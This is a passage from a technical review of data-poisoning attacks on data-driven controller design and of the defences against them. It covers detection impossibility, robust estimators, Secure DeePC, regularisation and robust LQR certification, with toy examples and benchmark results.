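The unaltered recording from one plant is identical to the altered recording from the other. Any detector must give the same result for both, so it either misses the attack or flags an unaltered recording. Shinohara and colleagues prove that such pairs exist whenever at least one store is unprotected, so no method can detect the attack or identify the altered channels with certainty from the dataset alone.

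Knowing at most how many channels the attacker has altered doesn't help. In the tank example, the honest recording has no altered channels and the poisoned one has one, so both fit a limit of one. A majority vote among sensors fails for a similar reason. If two thermometers agree and a third does not, the engineer can blame the third only if all three are supposed to measure the same temperature. An engineer who does not know C cannot tell a corrupted sensor from an uncorrupted one that measures something else. When C is known, enough redundancy among the sensors allows detection, and in practice an engineer often knows at least part of C. In the tank example, an engineer who has checked what the upper tank's sensor measures can rule out one of the two plants.

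It is sometimes possible to control a plant even when an attack cannot be detected. The two tank systems have the same A and B and differ only in what one sensor reads. Russo reports that Showkatbakhsh, Tabuada and Diggavi showed in 2016 that a bound on the number of attacked sensors, together with some observability conditions, is enough to derive a model useful for stabilising the original system. This is consistent with the impossibility of detection, because their method can produce a usable model without identifying which readings are false.

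Shinohara and colleagues' second limit is that the best worst-case performance an engineer can guarantee is the same with or without unprotected data. For any plant that agrees with the protected readings, the attacker could have produced whatever the unprotected stores contain by adding the difference between those contents and the plant's true outputs. Unprotected data therefore never rule out a plant, and if no outputs are protected, the whole recording rules out nothing. The result assumes that every unprotected channel might be corrupt. An engineer who thinks an attack unlikely may still get better average performance by using all the data, but can't guarantee it.

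The third limit applies to hard constraints, such as a maximum level or speed. Suppose the upper sensor must never read more than 4.5. The stored data suggest that its highest reading was 4, but they fit the sensor that reads the sum equally well, and that sensor would show 5 at the same levels. A sensor that added ten times the lower level would show 14. For any limit, some plant that fits the data breaks it, provided that at least one protected output is not zero at the start. The real plant may be safe, but the data cannot establish this. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every output with a hard safety limit should be kept in protected storage.

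### Estimators for sparse corruption

The attack on the tanks alters every reading in one channel. An attacker who can act only some of the time is much easier to defeat. Work by Feng, Yalcin, Lavaei and colleagues shows that, in that case, the engineer can sometimes recover the plant exactly without first finding the attacks.

The method replaces the squared errors in least squares with absolute errors. Suppose the engineer knows that a = 1.2 in the toy plant and applies an input of 1 five times, each time from rest. The next state should always be 1, but a disturbance pushes two of the five to -0.5. Least squares averages all five values and estimates b as 0.4, which gives K = -3 and an unstable loop. The sum of absolute errors is smallest at the median, so the new method correctly estimates b as 1. If the disturbance had hit three of the five, the median, and therefore the estimate, would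 have been -0.5.

*Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances* (2024) proves a general version of this. If the probability of an attack at each step is below 0.5, the absolute-error estimator recovers a linear system exactly, even when the disturbances are correlated and push consistently in one direction. The paper claims to be the first to allow such disturbances. Yalcin, Lavaei and Arcak had earlier obtained exact recovery when more than half the data was corrupt, presumably by restricting the attacker more tightly.

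Recovery is harder if the sensors do not measure the full state, since a disturbance can then affect the outputs for many steps. *System Identification from Partial Observations under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) considers a system whose response to any input dies out completely after a fixed number of steps. The estimator recovers this response exactly if any wrong estimate would add more to the total error on the clean steps than it could remove on the attacked steps. For systems whose response never dies out completely, *Bridging Batch and Streaming Estimations to System Identification under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives an estimation error that shrinks exponentially with k, the length of input history used, as long as p < 1/(2(k-1)). A longer history therefore gives a more accurate estimate but tolerates fewer attacks, with a limit of 10% of steps for k = 6 and 5% for k = 11. That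 paper minimises the sum of the lengths of the error vectors, where the earlier work summed the absolute errors in each output, and the accuracy no longer depends on the number of outputs.

In these results the attacker disturbs the plant itself, and the sensors accurately record what happened. Data poisoning instead alters the recorded data, but Russo's formula shows that any change to stored state readings is equivalent to some sequence of disturbances. An isolated false reading is equivalent to two disturbances, so a method that tolerates attacks on just under half the steps should tolerate isolated false readings in just under a quarter of the samples. This estimate assumes noise-free recordings of the full state.

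The impossibility result no longer applies if we assume that enough time steps are clean on all channels. Limiting the number of corrupted steps rules out the attack on the tanks, but limiting the number of corrupted channels does not. Shinohara and colleagues similarly mention a sufficiently long attack-free interval as one assumption that would make detection possible.

The timing of the attacks matters as well as their number. In the falsified toy recording, only one step in three disagrees with the true plant, well under half. But that step is the only one with a nonzero input, so it alone determines b, and minimising absolute errors still returns 0.5. The guarantees assume that the attack times are random and that the recording is long enough for the clean steps to dominate. An intruder with access to a stored file can choose which samples to alter, or alter all of them.

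### Protected data and Secure DeePC

If the engineer cannot assume that the attacker leaves most steps alone, the remaining option is to protect some of the data. This usually means encryption, authentication and physical security, which can be too expensive to provide for every sensor. Russo also suggests watermarking. The protection has to start at the sensor, because a secure archive does not correct readings that were falsified before they reached it. In Russo and Proutiere's tests, leaving the inputs untouched was nearly enough to prevent instability, but the limits proved by Shinohara and colleagues apply even with protected inputs. Their remedy, Secure DeePC, needs some protected outputs too.

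It is a version of data-enabled predictive control that uses fresh measurements to repair the unprotected part of the store, as follows:

1. At first, the controller plans with only the protected inputs and outputs. It ignores targets and limits on the other outputs, and adds a small random signal to each command so that the new data will be informative. It tightens the input limits slightly to leave room for this signal.
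2. Once the new inputs are sufficiently exciting, the controller fits a linear rule that predicts the unprotected outputs from recent inputs and protected outputs. It learns this rule entirely from fresh measurements.
3. It applies the rule to the protected part of the old recording, which gives the values that the unprotected sensors must have produced. Comparing these with the stored values reveals the attack.
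4. It then runs ordinary DeePC on the repaired recording, with all targets and limits in force.

The tank example shows why this works. If the upper sensor reads the sum of both levels, its fresh readings always equal 1.5 times the last lower level, minus half the lower level before that, plus the last two pump inputs. For the stored data at step 2, this rule gives 1.5 × 2.5 - 0.5 × 1 + 0 + 1 = 4.25. The stored reading is 2, so the attacker must have subtracted 2.25. If the sensor reads only the upper level, the fresh data yield a different rule, which gives 2 and matches the stored reading. The impossibility result still holds for the old recording alone, but the fresh measurements provide information from outside it.

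This depends on the protected outputs making the whole state observable, meaning that the engineer could work out the state from a run of protected readings and inputs. The lower tank's readings do this because the upper tank drains into the lower one. The method would fail if only the upper sensor were protected, since the lower tank doesn't affect the upper one. So choosing which sensors to protect requires some knowledge of the plant, or an earlier recording known to be clean.

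Secure DeePC also assumes that the plant is linear and noise-free, and that no new measurement has been falsified, even from sensors whose stored data are unprotected. Under these conditions, Shinohara and colleagues prove that the controller eventually performs as well as predictive control with an exact model. The proof assumes that the planning problem has a solution at the switch and at every later step. With one input and a ten-step window, the new inputs will almost certainly be exciting enough after 39 steps.

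The test of Secure DeePC used a simulated inverted pendulum on a cart, with 120 stored samples taken every 0.1 seconds. The position and angle readings were protected, and the attacker subtracted the cart's position from its stored velocity. Ordinary DeePC with regularisation diverged in all 20 trials. A controller that used only the protected data tracked its targets well but exceeded the velocity limit at around 5 and 15 seconds. Secure DeePC slightly exceeded the velocity limit at the beginning, while it was still ignoring the velocity output, then tracked its targets within all the limits.

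The initial violation follows directly from the third limit, and on a real machine it could cause an accident. The simulation also covers only one attack, on a system without noise. In that system, a random signal of at most 0.0001 was enough to learn the rule, on an input that could range from -5 to 5. Ordinary sensor noise would hide such a small signal, so the engineer would have to disturb the plant much more. Even then the repair would be only approximate, and Shinohara and colleagues leave a guarantee for that case to future work.

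## Constraining or penalising the learned parameters

An engineer who can neither protect the recording nor repair it can still restrict which controllers the fit may return. A hard limit rules some controllers out, while a penalty, which control engineers call regularisation, only makes them score worse in the fit. Either is easy to add to an existing fit, but the engineer has to know roughly which controllers are safe and can't reliably learn that from a poisoned recording.

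### Limits on a single gain

The toy plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with u(t) = Kx(t) is stable for K between -2.2 and -0.2. From a starting state of 1, the squared states add up to 1/(1 - (1.2 + K)²). If control effort is not penalised, the best gain is K = -1.2, which gives a sum of 1.00.

Limiting the magnitude of K to 2 stops the attack that halves the estimate of b. It still allows K = 0, which leaves the plant to grow by 20% a step, and positive gains up to 2, which make it grow faster. Tightening the limit to 0.5 doesn't help, because it still allows K = 0 and also excludes the best gain. The best remaining gain, -0.5, raises the sum on clean data to 1.96, almost double what the best gain gives. Both limits leave the controller exposed because they are centred on zero, which is not a safe gain for a plant that is unstable on its own.

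An interval from -1.8 to -0.6 works much better. Every gain in it keeps the closed-loop number between -0.6 and 0.6, so the sum never exceeds 1.56, and the interval still includes the best gain. The falsified toy recording gives K = -2.4. Projection, which replaces a forbidden value with the nearest allowed one, changes this to -1.8. The attack that inflates the estimate of b to 8 gives K = -0.15, which projection changes to -0.6. Both attacks now worsen performance by 56%, but neither makes the loop unstable.

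However, the interval is safe only if the engineer's model of the plant is roughly right. With b = 1, every gain in the interval stabilises the plant only if the true a lies between 0.8 and 1.6. With a = 1.2, the true b has to lie between about 0.33 and 1.22. If the engineer knows that b = 1 and that a lies between a₁ and a₂, the gains that are safe for every such plant run from -1 - a₁ to 1 - a₂. The width of that range is 2 - (a₂ - a₁), so no gain is safe for every such plant if a₂ - a₁ is 2 or more.

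This knowledge of the plant has to come from a source the attacker could not reach, such as a physical calculation, a protected experiment or a gain that has already run safely on the machine. Shinohara and colleagues proved that nobody can detect poisoning from the dataset alone, so the engineer cannot certify the recording first and then derive limits from it. Limits derived from poisoned data can also do harm. For example, an interval of 0.6 either side of the gain fitted from the falsified recording runs from -3.0 to -1.8, which excludes the best gain, and two thirds of the gains in it make the system unstable.

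### Limits on several parameters

When a controller has more than one parameter, separate limits on each can poorly match the set of safe controllers. For the six-parameter controller for the flexible transmission, Russo and Proutiere give clean parameters of roughly 0.33, -0.61, 0.72, -0.66, 0.48 and -0.13. Each parameter multiplies a term that accumulates past errors, so their sum, 0.13, sets how strongly the controller corrects a persistent error. If the sum is negative, the controller pushes a persistent error the wrong way and the loop is unstable. Even if the engineer knew the right values and let each parameter move by only 10% of its size, the sum could fall to -0.16, so the limits would still allow unstable controllers.

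It would be better to constrain the sum itself. Requiring it to be positive adds one linear constraint, which keeps the VRFT fit convex. The engineer only needs to know whether the plant's output eventually rises or falls when the input rises. The constraint prevents one cause of instability but not the others.

The engineer should also put limits into the fit, because trimming a gain afterwards can leave the system unstable. In an invented plant with two states, each with its own input, the first state grows 3.5-fold at each step without control and the second vanishes after one step. With no penalty on control effort, the best gain matrix has -3.5 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere. If the engineer trims this gain to limit every entry to a magnitude of 2, the first entry becomes -2 and the first state still grows by 50% a step. A fit that included the limit could find the gain with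 rows (-2, 1.5) and (-1.5, -1.5), which respects the same limit and brings any state to zero in two steps.

The limit is easy to include in VRFT but harder to include in direct linear-quadratic control. To keep that problem convex, the solver optimises over a matrix P and the product GP, where G holds the weights on the recorded transitions. It then recovers the gain K by multiplying by the inverse of P, so a limit on the entries of K is not a convex constraint on the solver's variables. The engineer can instead limit the size of KP, which is linear in those variables. Since P is at least the identity matrix, this also limits K, but it excludes some gains that would meet the original limit.

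Russo and Proutiere recommend only one restriction of this kind, which is to use fewer parameters. Their bound on how far an attack can shift the parameters grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Dropping terms cannot raise the other factors in the bound, so going from six parameters to three lowers it by at least 29%. But a smaller controller may perform worse on clean data, and it can still be poisoned, as in the toy plant, whose controller has a single parameter.

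Neither of the 2021 papers on VRFT proposes or tests hard limits, projection onto an allowed set or adversarial training as a defence. The "max-min" problem and projection step that both papers describe are part of the attacker's search. Russo and Proutiere leave defences beyond input checks to future work. In the building study, Russo and colleagues advise careful experiments and secure storage. That study used three parameters and the transmission study used six, but they also used different plants and measures of harm, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the number of parameters. The case for hard limits therefore rests on calculations like those above, and how well such limits would work against an optimised attack on a realistic plant is an open question.

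### Where a penalty pulls the controller

The most common penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the fitting error. In VRFT this replaces ΦᵀΦ with ΦᵀΦ + λI, which adds λ to its smallest singular value. Altering the data then has much less effect on combinations of parameters that the experiment barely excited. However, the penalty also pulls every parameter towards zero, and whether that is safe depends on the parameter.

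Suppose the engineer in the toy example knows that a = 1.2 and estimates b from the one recorded step with a nonzero input. On clean data the squared error is (1 - b)². Adding b² as a penalty moves the best estimate from 1 to 0.5, and the engineer's formula then gives K = -2.4, the same unstable gain that the attack produced. Penalising the gain instead pulls K towards zero, where the system is also unstable.

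A pull towards a trusted gain makes more sense. Say the engineer has good reason to trust K = -1, and chooses K to minimise

(1.2 + bK)² + λ(K + 1)²,

with the estimated b in the first term. With λ = 0.25, clean data give K = -1.16, which costs less than 1% in performance. The falsified recording gives K = -1.7, which is stable at 1.33 times the optimal cost. But the attacker who inflates b to 8 still gets K = -0.15, because the first term now outweighs the penalty by a factor of 256. The interval from -1.8 to -0.6 stopped that attack. A penalty can always be outbid in this way unless the attacker's changes are limited.

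### The penalty in direct linear-quadratic control

The penalty that researchers have actually tested against poisoning is different again. It pulls the design towards the controller that least-squares identification would give. Sasahara adds it to the control cost as

γ‖ΠG‖², where Π = I - Γ†Γ.

Γ is the matrix of recorded inputs stacked on the recorded states, Γ† is its pseudoinverse, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

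G combines recorded transitions so that they add up to a chosen state and input. A recording usually has more transitions than this requires, so many choices of G describe the same gain. These choices differ by combinations in which the states and inputs both cancel, and Π removes those combinations. If the data are clean, the next states cancel too and the choice of G makes no difference, but inaccurate data leave a remainder that the solver can exploit.

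The clean toy readings are 1, 1.2, 2.44 and 2.928, with inputs 0, 1 and 0. Suppose the last reading is recorded as 3.028, an error of 0.1. Subtracting the third transition from 2.44 times the first gives a state and input of 0, but a next state of 2.44 × 1.2 - 3.028 = -0.1. According to this combination, a plant at rest moves to -0.1 without any input. Adding 12 copies of it to the first transition gives a state of 1, an input of 0 and a next state of 1.2 - 1.2 = 0. The plant therefore appears to go from 1 to 0 in one step without control. Without a penalty, the solver returns K = 0 and reports the lowest possible cost, while the real plant's state grows without bound. An error of 0.001 would have the same effect, with 1,200 copies.

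ΠG is the part of the weights made up of these cancelling combinations, so the penalty discourages the trick. In *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design*, Dörfler, Tesi and De Persis (2021) proved that forcing ΠG to zero gives exactly the same controller as estimating A and B by least squares and treating the estimates as exact. They also proved that a large enough finite γ gives this controller if the penalty uses the norm itself. Sasahara squares the norm, so the design generally approaches the least-squares one as γ grows. On the recording with the wrong last reading, least squares estimates a as about 1.24 and b as about 0.96. The resulting gain is -1.29, and its LQR cost is less than 1% above the optimum.

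So the penalty fixes a weakness of the direct method but leaves the weaknesses of least squares, as the falsified toy recording that fits b = 0.5 exactly shows. Any combination of its samples that cancels the states and inputs also cancels the next states. The direct method therefore has no mismatch to exploit, the penalty has nothing to correct, and K = -2.4 for every γ. Dörfler and colleagues note that all penalty weights give the same answer when the data are noise-free, and a recording altered to fit another plant exactly meets that condition.

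Dörfler and colleagues proved that, under ordinary disturbances, the least-squares design stabilises the plant whenever the signal is large enough relative to the noise, whatever the noise's statistics. In simulation, they compared their penalty with an older one that promotes robust stability. The older penalty did better when the noise was relatively large and worse otherwise, and a blend of the two performed very well. *On Tikhonov Regularization for Direct and Indirect Data-Driven LQR Control* (2026) starts from a newer form of the direct problem, whose solution already coincides with the least-squares design, and adds another penalty. This order makes sense because ΠG deals only with the exploitable part of the error, and making the design robust to the rest is a separate task.

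### Sasahara's stability condition

Sasahara argues that results about disturbances do not carry over directly to poisoning, because an attacker alters the data afterwards and can change the inputs as well. He therefore derives a separate condition. Let Z be the clean matrix of next states, and let Δ_Z and Δ_Γ be the attacker's changes to Z and Γ. The signal-to-perturbation ratio is

μ = the smaller of ‖Z‖/‖Δ_Z‖ and σ_min(Γ)/‖Δ_Γ‖,

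where the norms are now largest singular values. The loop is stable if

μ > 1 / (√(1 + 1/(2‖Z‖²‖M‖)) - 1), where M = GPGᵀ.

If ‖Z‖²‖M‖ is 1, the required ratio is about 4.5, so the condition allows changes of up to 22% of the signal. If ‖Z‖²‖M‖ is 10, the ratio must exceed about 40, which lowers the limit to 2.5%. For larger values, the required ratio is about four times ‖Z‖²‖M‖. The penalty is meant to make the condition easier to meet by keeping G and P small, which makes M small. Exciting data also make it easier to meet by raising σ_min(Γ), much as they do in the bound for VRFT.

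On the clean toy recording, ‖Z‖²‖M‖ is about 37 and the required ratio is about 147. With these values, the condition covers changes of up to about 0.006 to the states and inputs in Γ. The attack on the toy plant changed two readings by 0.5 and 0.6. The condition guarantees nothing for the wide range of changes between that limit and the size of the attack, although many of them would be harmless.

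A more awkward problem is that the attacker influences the size of M, because G and P in the formula are the solution computed from the poisoned data. With the falsified recording, the required ratio rises to about 570, while the actual ratio is 1.8. After the fit, the engineer can compute M and, given a trusted bound on the attacker's changes, check whether the condition holds for that controller. But the condition gives the engineer no reliable number before seeing the data.

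### Results on six systems

Sasahara tested the penalty on his six simulated benchmarks, raising γ a hundredfold in each case. The bound ε is relative to the size of the data, and he varied its value across systems.

| System | ε | γ | Attack success rate | Relative control performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.0001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 1.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Aircraft pitch | 0.00001 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1.00 to 0.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
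| Inverted pendulum | 0.001 | 0.01 to 1 | 1.00 to 0.05 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Ball and beam | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 1.00 to 0.05 | 1.03 to 1.00 |
| Motor | 0.001 | 0.01 to 1 | 1.00 to 0.30 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Three tanks | 0.01 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 1.00 to 0.30 | 1.06 to 1.00 |

This is the best evidence for any defence in this section. The attack worked every time with the weaker penalty, and the stronger one stopped it in most trials on every system. Sasahara's formulas for the attacker's gradient include γ, so the attacker appears to have known about the penalty. However, each rate comes from only 20 trials, so 0.05 is a single unstable loop and 0.00 is compatible with a true rate of several per cent. The search also followed only one gradient path, and ε stayed fixed for each system. In Sasahara's separate comparison of attack sizes, γ was 1 throughout and larger changes still made loops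 unstable, so the penalty means an attack must be larger to succeed, but does not remove the danger.

The last column of the table measures performance under random noise, not under attack, so it does not show that the protection comes without a loss of performance. With clean data the method returns the exact optimum, so to get a meaningful comparison Sasahara added uniform random noise, at a level where the loops stayed stable, and measured the cost of the resulting controllers. For the inverted pendulum, the cost fell from 6.22 times the optimum at γ = 0.0001 to 1.00 times at γ = 100. A stronger penalty clearly improves performance under random noise, as one would expect of a penalty designed for noise. The controllers that remained stable under attack may have performed much worse. In the toy plant, for example, a loop that an attacker has pushed to K = -2.15 still counts as stable, but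 its cost is more than ten times the optimum.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The useful values of γ differed a lot between systems. At γ = 0.001 the aircraft had no unstable loops in 20 trials, while at γ = 0.01 every attack on the motor succeeded, though with larger changes to the data. Sasahara could compare values because he knew the true plants and could see which loops were unstable. An engineer usually has to choose γ from the recording, for example by checking which value does best on a held-out part, but that part is poisoned too if the whole recording is.

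For example, with the toy penalty and a trusted gain of -1, λ = 0 looks ideal on the falsified recording, because K = -2.4 appears to bring the state to zero in one step. An engineer who trusts that result switches the defence off. The best choice for the true plant is λ = 1.5, which happens to bring the gain back to exactly -1.2. If the recording is clean, the best choice is λ = 0 again. The right strength therefore depends on whether there has been an attack, which only data from outside the recording can show.

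Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) studied the same question for classifiers in *Regularization can help mitigate poisoning attacks... with the right hyperparameters*. They argue that earlier studies underestimated regularisation because those studies kept the strength of the penalty fixed as the attack grew. In their own setup, the defender chooses the strength in response to the attack, and the attacker anticipates this. A penalty on the squared weights then dampened the attacks on logistic regression.

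*Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) extends this to neural networks and to penalties on absolute weights, using standard image datasets. A penalty strength fixed in advance hurt accuracy on clean data if it was too high and left the classifier fragile if it was too low. Choosing the strength on a small trusted set of examples gave both accuracy and robustness, whether or not there was an attack. The chosen strength rose as the attacker added more poisoned examples, as it does in the toy plant.

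These results may not hold for controllers, because an attacker with access to a control recording may alter all of it, whereas in both studies the attacker only adds false examples to a training set whose other examples remain genuine. The penalties in these studies also pull the weights towards zero, so making them too strong degrades the model. Making Sasahara's penalty too strong does little harm, because a very large γ at worst returns the least-squares controller. However, no γ helps against a recording that fits a false plant exactly.

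A little trusted data is still valuable. In the noiseless toy plant, one trusted step with a nonzero input would reveal b and make the penalty unnecessary. On a noisy machine, a short protected experiment may provide too little data to fit a good controller but enough to show which of several candidate controllers behaves badly. Another option is to attack each setting in simulation and keep the one whose worst-case performance is best. *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control* lists this as future work for predictive controllers. The simulations require a trustworthy model of the plant.

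### An attack on every stabilising design

In April 2026, Digge and colleagues published an attack that does not depend on how the engineer computes the controller, so limits and penalties may make no difference to it. The attacker rewrites the recorded states so that they appear to come from a plant with the matrix A + δI instead of A, and the same B. For any gain K, each eigenvalue of the apparent closed loop is then the true one plus δ. If K stabilises the apparent plant, the apparent eigenvalues all have magnitude below 1, so when δ has magnitude 2 or more, the true ones all have magnitude above 1.

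In the toy plant, δ = -2 makes a look like -0.8. The readings 1, 1.2, 2.44 and 2.928 become 1, -0.8, 1.64 and -1.312. Gains between -0.2 and 1.8 stabilise the apparent plant, but the real one needs gains between -2.2 and -0.2, so no gain stabilises both. The engineer's formula gives K = 0.8, which makes the real state double at every step.

The simplest attack changes only the matrix of next states. An engineer can catch this in a continuous recording, because each next state should reappear as the following step's state. Digge and colleagues therefore also give a step-by-step construction that produces a consistent trajectory. They tested both versions with δ = -2 on the batch reactor used by De Persis and Tesi, with 15 time steps. In each case the solver found a gain that appeared to stabilise the plant, but every eigenvalue of the true closed loop lay outside the unit circle. The result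 was the same with added random noise of up to 0.05.

The proof by Digge and colleagues assumes that the engineer's gain stabilises the apparent plant. Sasahara's penalised design meets this assumption when the altered data fit the apparent plant exactly, because for any γ its constraints require the apparent closed loop to be stable. Raising γ therefore cannot stop this attack. Digge and colleagues did not test a penalised design, but their proof covers it.

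If hard limits still allow a gain that stabilises the apparent plant, a fit that requires apparent stability will return one, and the real loop will be unstable. Limiting the magnitude of K to 2 fails in this way because it allows K = 0.8. If the limits contain only gains that stabilise the real plant, the same proof shows that none of them can stabilise the apparent one. With the interval from -1.8 to -0.6, a fit that requires apparent stability therefore has no solution, so the engineer learns that the recording and the trusted knowledge disagree. Projection would give K = -0.6, which looks unstable on the recording but is stable on the real plant. To use that gain, the engineer has to trust the limits over the data.

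A strong penalty for departing from a trusted gain can work in the same way. With a trusted gain of -1 and λ = 0.25, the altered recording gives K = 0.44, which makes the real loop unstable. Raising λ to 4 gives K = -0.64, and the real loop is stable. The stronger penalty makes performance on clean data about 3% worse, and it means the engineer is mostly using the gain they already trusted.

The attack is also easy to notice. In the toy example, the falsified readings alternate in sign, which anyone who knew roughly how the plant behaves would question. In the reactor simulation, the falsified states grew exponentially away from the true ones. Digge and colleagues proved that this kind of uniform shift needs a δ of at least 2 to defeat every stabilising gain. They suggest that an attacker who shifts only the most vulnerable directions could succeed with much smaller changes, but leave that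 to future work.

A smaller shift can still defeat a particular design. With δ = 1.5, the toy plant appears to have a = 2.7, the engineer's formula gives K = -2.7, and the real closed-loop number is -1.5. Yet any gain between -2.2 and -1.7 stabilises both the real plant and the apparent one. The engineer misses these gains because the formula gives the best controller for only the plant that the recording describes.

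## Designing for every perturbation within a bound

In robust design, the engineer first chooses the perturbation bound ε, then looks for a gain K that keeps the closed loop A + BK stable for every plant the recording could have come from under that bound, not just the plant that fits the recording best. There is no other limit on the gain.

### Which plants a recording allows

Clean data satisfy Z = AX + BU, and Sasahara lets the attacker change any entry of Z, X and U by up to ε. Stacked together, the changes form a matrix Δ with 2n + m rows and one column for each of the T samples. The solver needs a single inequality on the whole matrix, not a separate limit on each entry. If no entry exceeds ε, the squares of all the entries add up to at most ε²(2n + m)T, and so

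ΔΔᵀ ⪯ ε²(2n + m)T · I,

where M ⪯ N means that N - M has no negative eigenvalues.

A plant is compatible with the recording if removing some allowed Δ leaves data that the plant could have produced exactly. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2025), in *Data Informativity under Data Perturbation*, prove that this is the same as a condition on the plant's residuals R = Z - AX - BU:

RRᵀ ⪯ ε²(2n + m)T · (I + AAᵀ + BBᵀ).

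The terms AAᵀ and BBᵀ appear because errors in the recorded states and inputs enter the residuals multiplied by A and B. If process disturbances alone affected the data, the bracket would contain only I. Earlier work on measurement errors also assumed that the signal was large compared with the errors, and Kaminaga and Sasahara remove that assumption.

On the clean toy recording, the condition requires the squared residuals to sum to at most 9ε²(1 + a² + b²). With ε = 0.1, the compatible plants fill an ellipse in which a ranges from 0.98 to 1.42 and b from 0.44 to 1.76. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1.

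### One proof of stability for all of them

Nobody can check the eigenvalues of infinitely many plants one at a time. The usual way round this is a Lyapunov function, a quadratic measure of the state's size that shrinks at every step, which proves that the loop is stable. Kaminaga and Sasahara look for one gain K and one positive definite matrix P such that

P - (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ ≻ 0

for every compatible A and B, where ≻ 0 means that all eigenvalues are positive. If such a pair exists, they call the data informative for quadratic stabilisation.

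Both the stability condition and the compatibility condition are quadratic in A and B. If the engineer can subtract some non-negative multiple α of the second from the first and still have a positive result for every A and B, compatible or not, then every compatible plant is stable. This replaces infinitely many conditions with one matrix inequality that is linear in P, KP and α, so a solver can handle it. Kaminaga and Sasahara prove that, under the matrix bound above, a suitable α exists whenever a suitable K and P do.

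With a single state, P cancels and the condition is that a + bK stays between -1 and 1. For the toy recording at ε = 0.1, the safest gain is -1.09, and a + bK has magnitude 0.83 for the worst compatible plant. At ε = 0.12, the safest gain is -1.037 and the worst-case magnitude is 0.995, so at a slightly larger ε no gain meets the condition.

A gain certified this close to the limit tolerates almost no error. Rounding -1.037 to -1.04 when programming the controller is enough to lose the certificate. Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, study this problem for data affected by process noise and give a semidefinite program that finds the least fragile gain.

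### What the guarantee says about cost

Sasahara adds a performance requirement. The engineer picks a cost level, and the program searches for a gain that meets both that level and the stability condition. If the program has a solution, the loop is stable for every change to the data within ε, and if the data are unchanged, the cost is at most the chosen level.

Sasahara writes that the controller recovers optimal performance on clean data. That would follow only if the optimal cost were itself a feasible level, and generally it isn't, because the same P has to bound the cost and prove stability for every compatible plant. As ε grows, more plants become compatible and the lowest feasible level rises. For the toy plant, with control effort free:

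| ε | Gain | Lowest feasible cost level | Cost on the true plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | -1.17 | 1.21 | 1.00 |
| 0.10 | -1.09 | 3.29 | 1.01 |
| 0.12 | -1.037 | about 104 | 1.03 |

In the toy plant, the safest gain happens to stay close to the best one, but the certified level still becomes useless well before the program fails.

The inequalities give slightly more than Sasahara claims. They require P - (A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ to be at least the identity matrix for every compatible plant, so the cost level holds for all of them. A solution therefore also limits the cost under attack, although the limit may be very loose.

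### The measured cost of robustness

Sasahara minimised the cost level for each ε on the six benchmarks and compared the resulting controller's cost with the optimum. ε is relative to the size of the data, so 10⁻⁶ is one part in a million.

| System | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 1.05 | 1.42 | none | none | none |
| Suspension | 1.01 | 1.24 | 5.62 | none | none |
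| Inverted pendulum | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.38 | none | none |
| Aircraft pitch | 1.20 | 3.21 | none | none | none |
| Ball and beam | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.86 | none |
| Three tanks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | none | none |

"None" means that the program had no solution. At 10⁻⁶ the protection barely raises the cost for any system except the aircraft, where it adds 20%. By 10⁻³ only the ball and beam has a certified controller, at almost three times the optimal cost.

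These bounds are very small. Sasahara's program assumes that the clean data fit a linear plant exactly, so ε has to cover ordinary measurement error as well as anything an attacker adds. A 12-bit converter rounds its readings by up to about 0.012% of its range, which exceeds 10⁻⁴, so rounding alone could use up the whole bound.

A fair comparison with regularisation must use the attack sizes from Sasahara's regularisation tests, which differed between systems. At those sizes, the robust program had no solution for the motor, the inverted pendulum or the three tanks. It had solutions for the other three systems, but their costs were 5.62 times the optimum for the suspension, 3.21 times for the aircraft and 2.86 times for the ball and beam. On each of those three systems, regularisation with the stronger penalty had left at most one loop in 20 unstable, with a cost within 1% of the optimum.

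Regularisation looks much better on these numbers, but Sasahara measured its costs under random noise and its success rates with a limited search for attacks. The robust certificate covers every change within ε, including any the search missed, so it may be worth having if the machine can tolerate three to six times the optimal cost.

The engineer can also keep the regularised controller and use the robust inequality only to test it. With K fixed, the solver solves only for P and α, and the engineer can raise ε until the solver fails. On the clean toy recording, the ordinary least-squares gain of -1.2 stays certified up to about ε = 0.097, and the robust gain extends this only to 0.12. Running this test on the six benchmarks would show how much certified protection the regularised controllers already have, but Sasahara doesn't report it.

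### Why the program can fail when a good gain exists

When the program has no solution, the method has failed to certify a controller, but a stabilising controller may still exist. All six benchmark plants can be stabilised, and an engineer who knew A and B could do it easily. Several steps in the method make the requirement stricter than the attacker's actual limit warrants.

The largest of these is probably the conversion from a limit on each entry to a limit on the whole matrix. A matrix that satisfies the converted bound can have a single entry as large as ε√((2n + m)T). With four states, one input and ten samples, that is about 9.5ε, so the design must tolerate a false reading almost ten times as large as the attacker can make. In the toy example, the gain -1.03 stabilises every plant compatible with the original entry-by-entry limit up to about ε = 0.155, but the program no longer finds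 a controller at ε = 0.12.

Sasahara's benchmark tests add a further margin. The attacker's change to each data matrix scales with that matrix's size, but the robust program multiplies ε by the largest entry in any of them. If the states grow much larger than the inputs during the experiment, the program guards against larger changes to the inputs than the attacker is allowed to make.

Kaminaga and Sasahara reduce the loss from the conversion by letting the solver choose the matrix bound and the controller together. The more obvious two-step method finds the smallest matrix bound that covers every allowed change, then designs a controller for it. They compared the two methods on a one-state plant with a = 1.2 and b = 0.6, using 20 samples with errors of up to 0.15 in each entry. Only the joint method found a controller, even though its set of plants was larger, because the extra plants lay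 in directions that the gain could handle.

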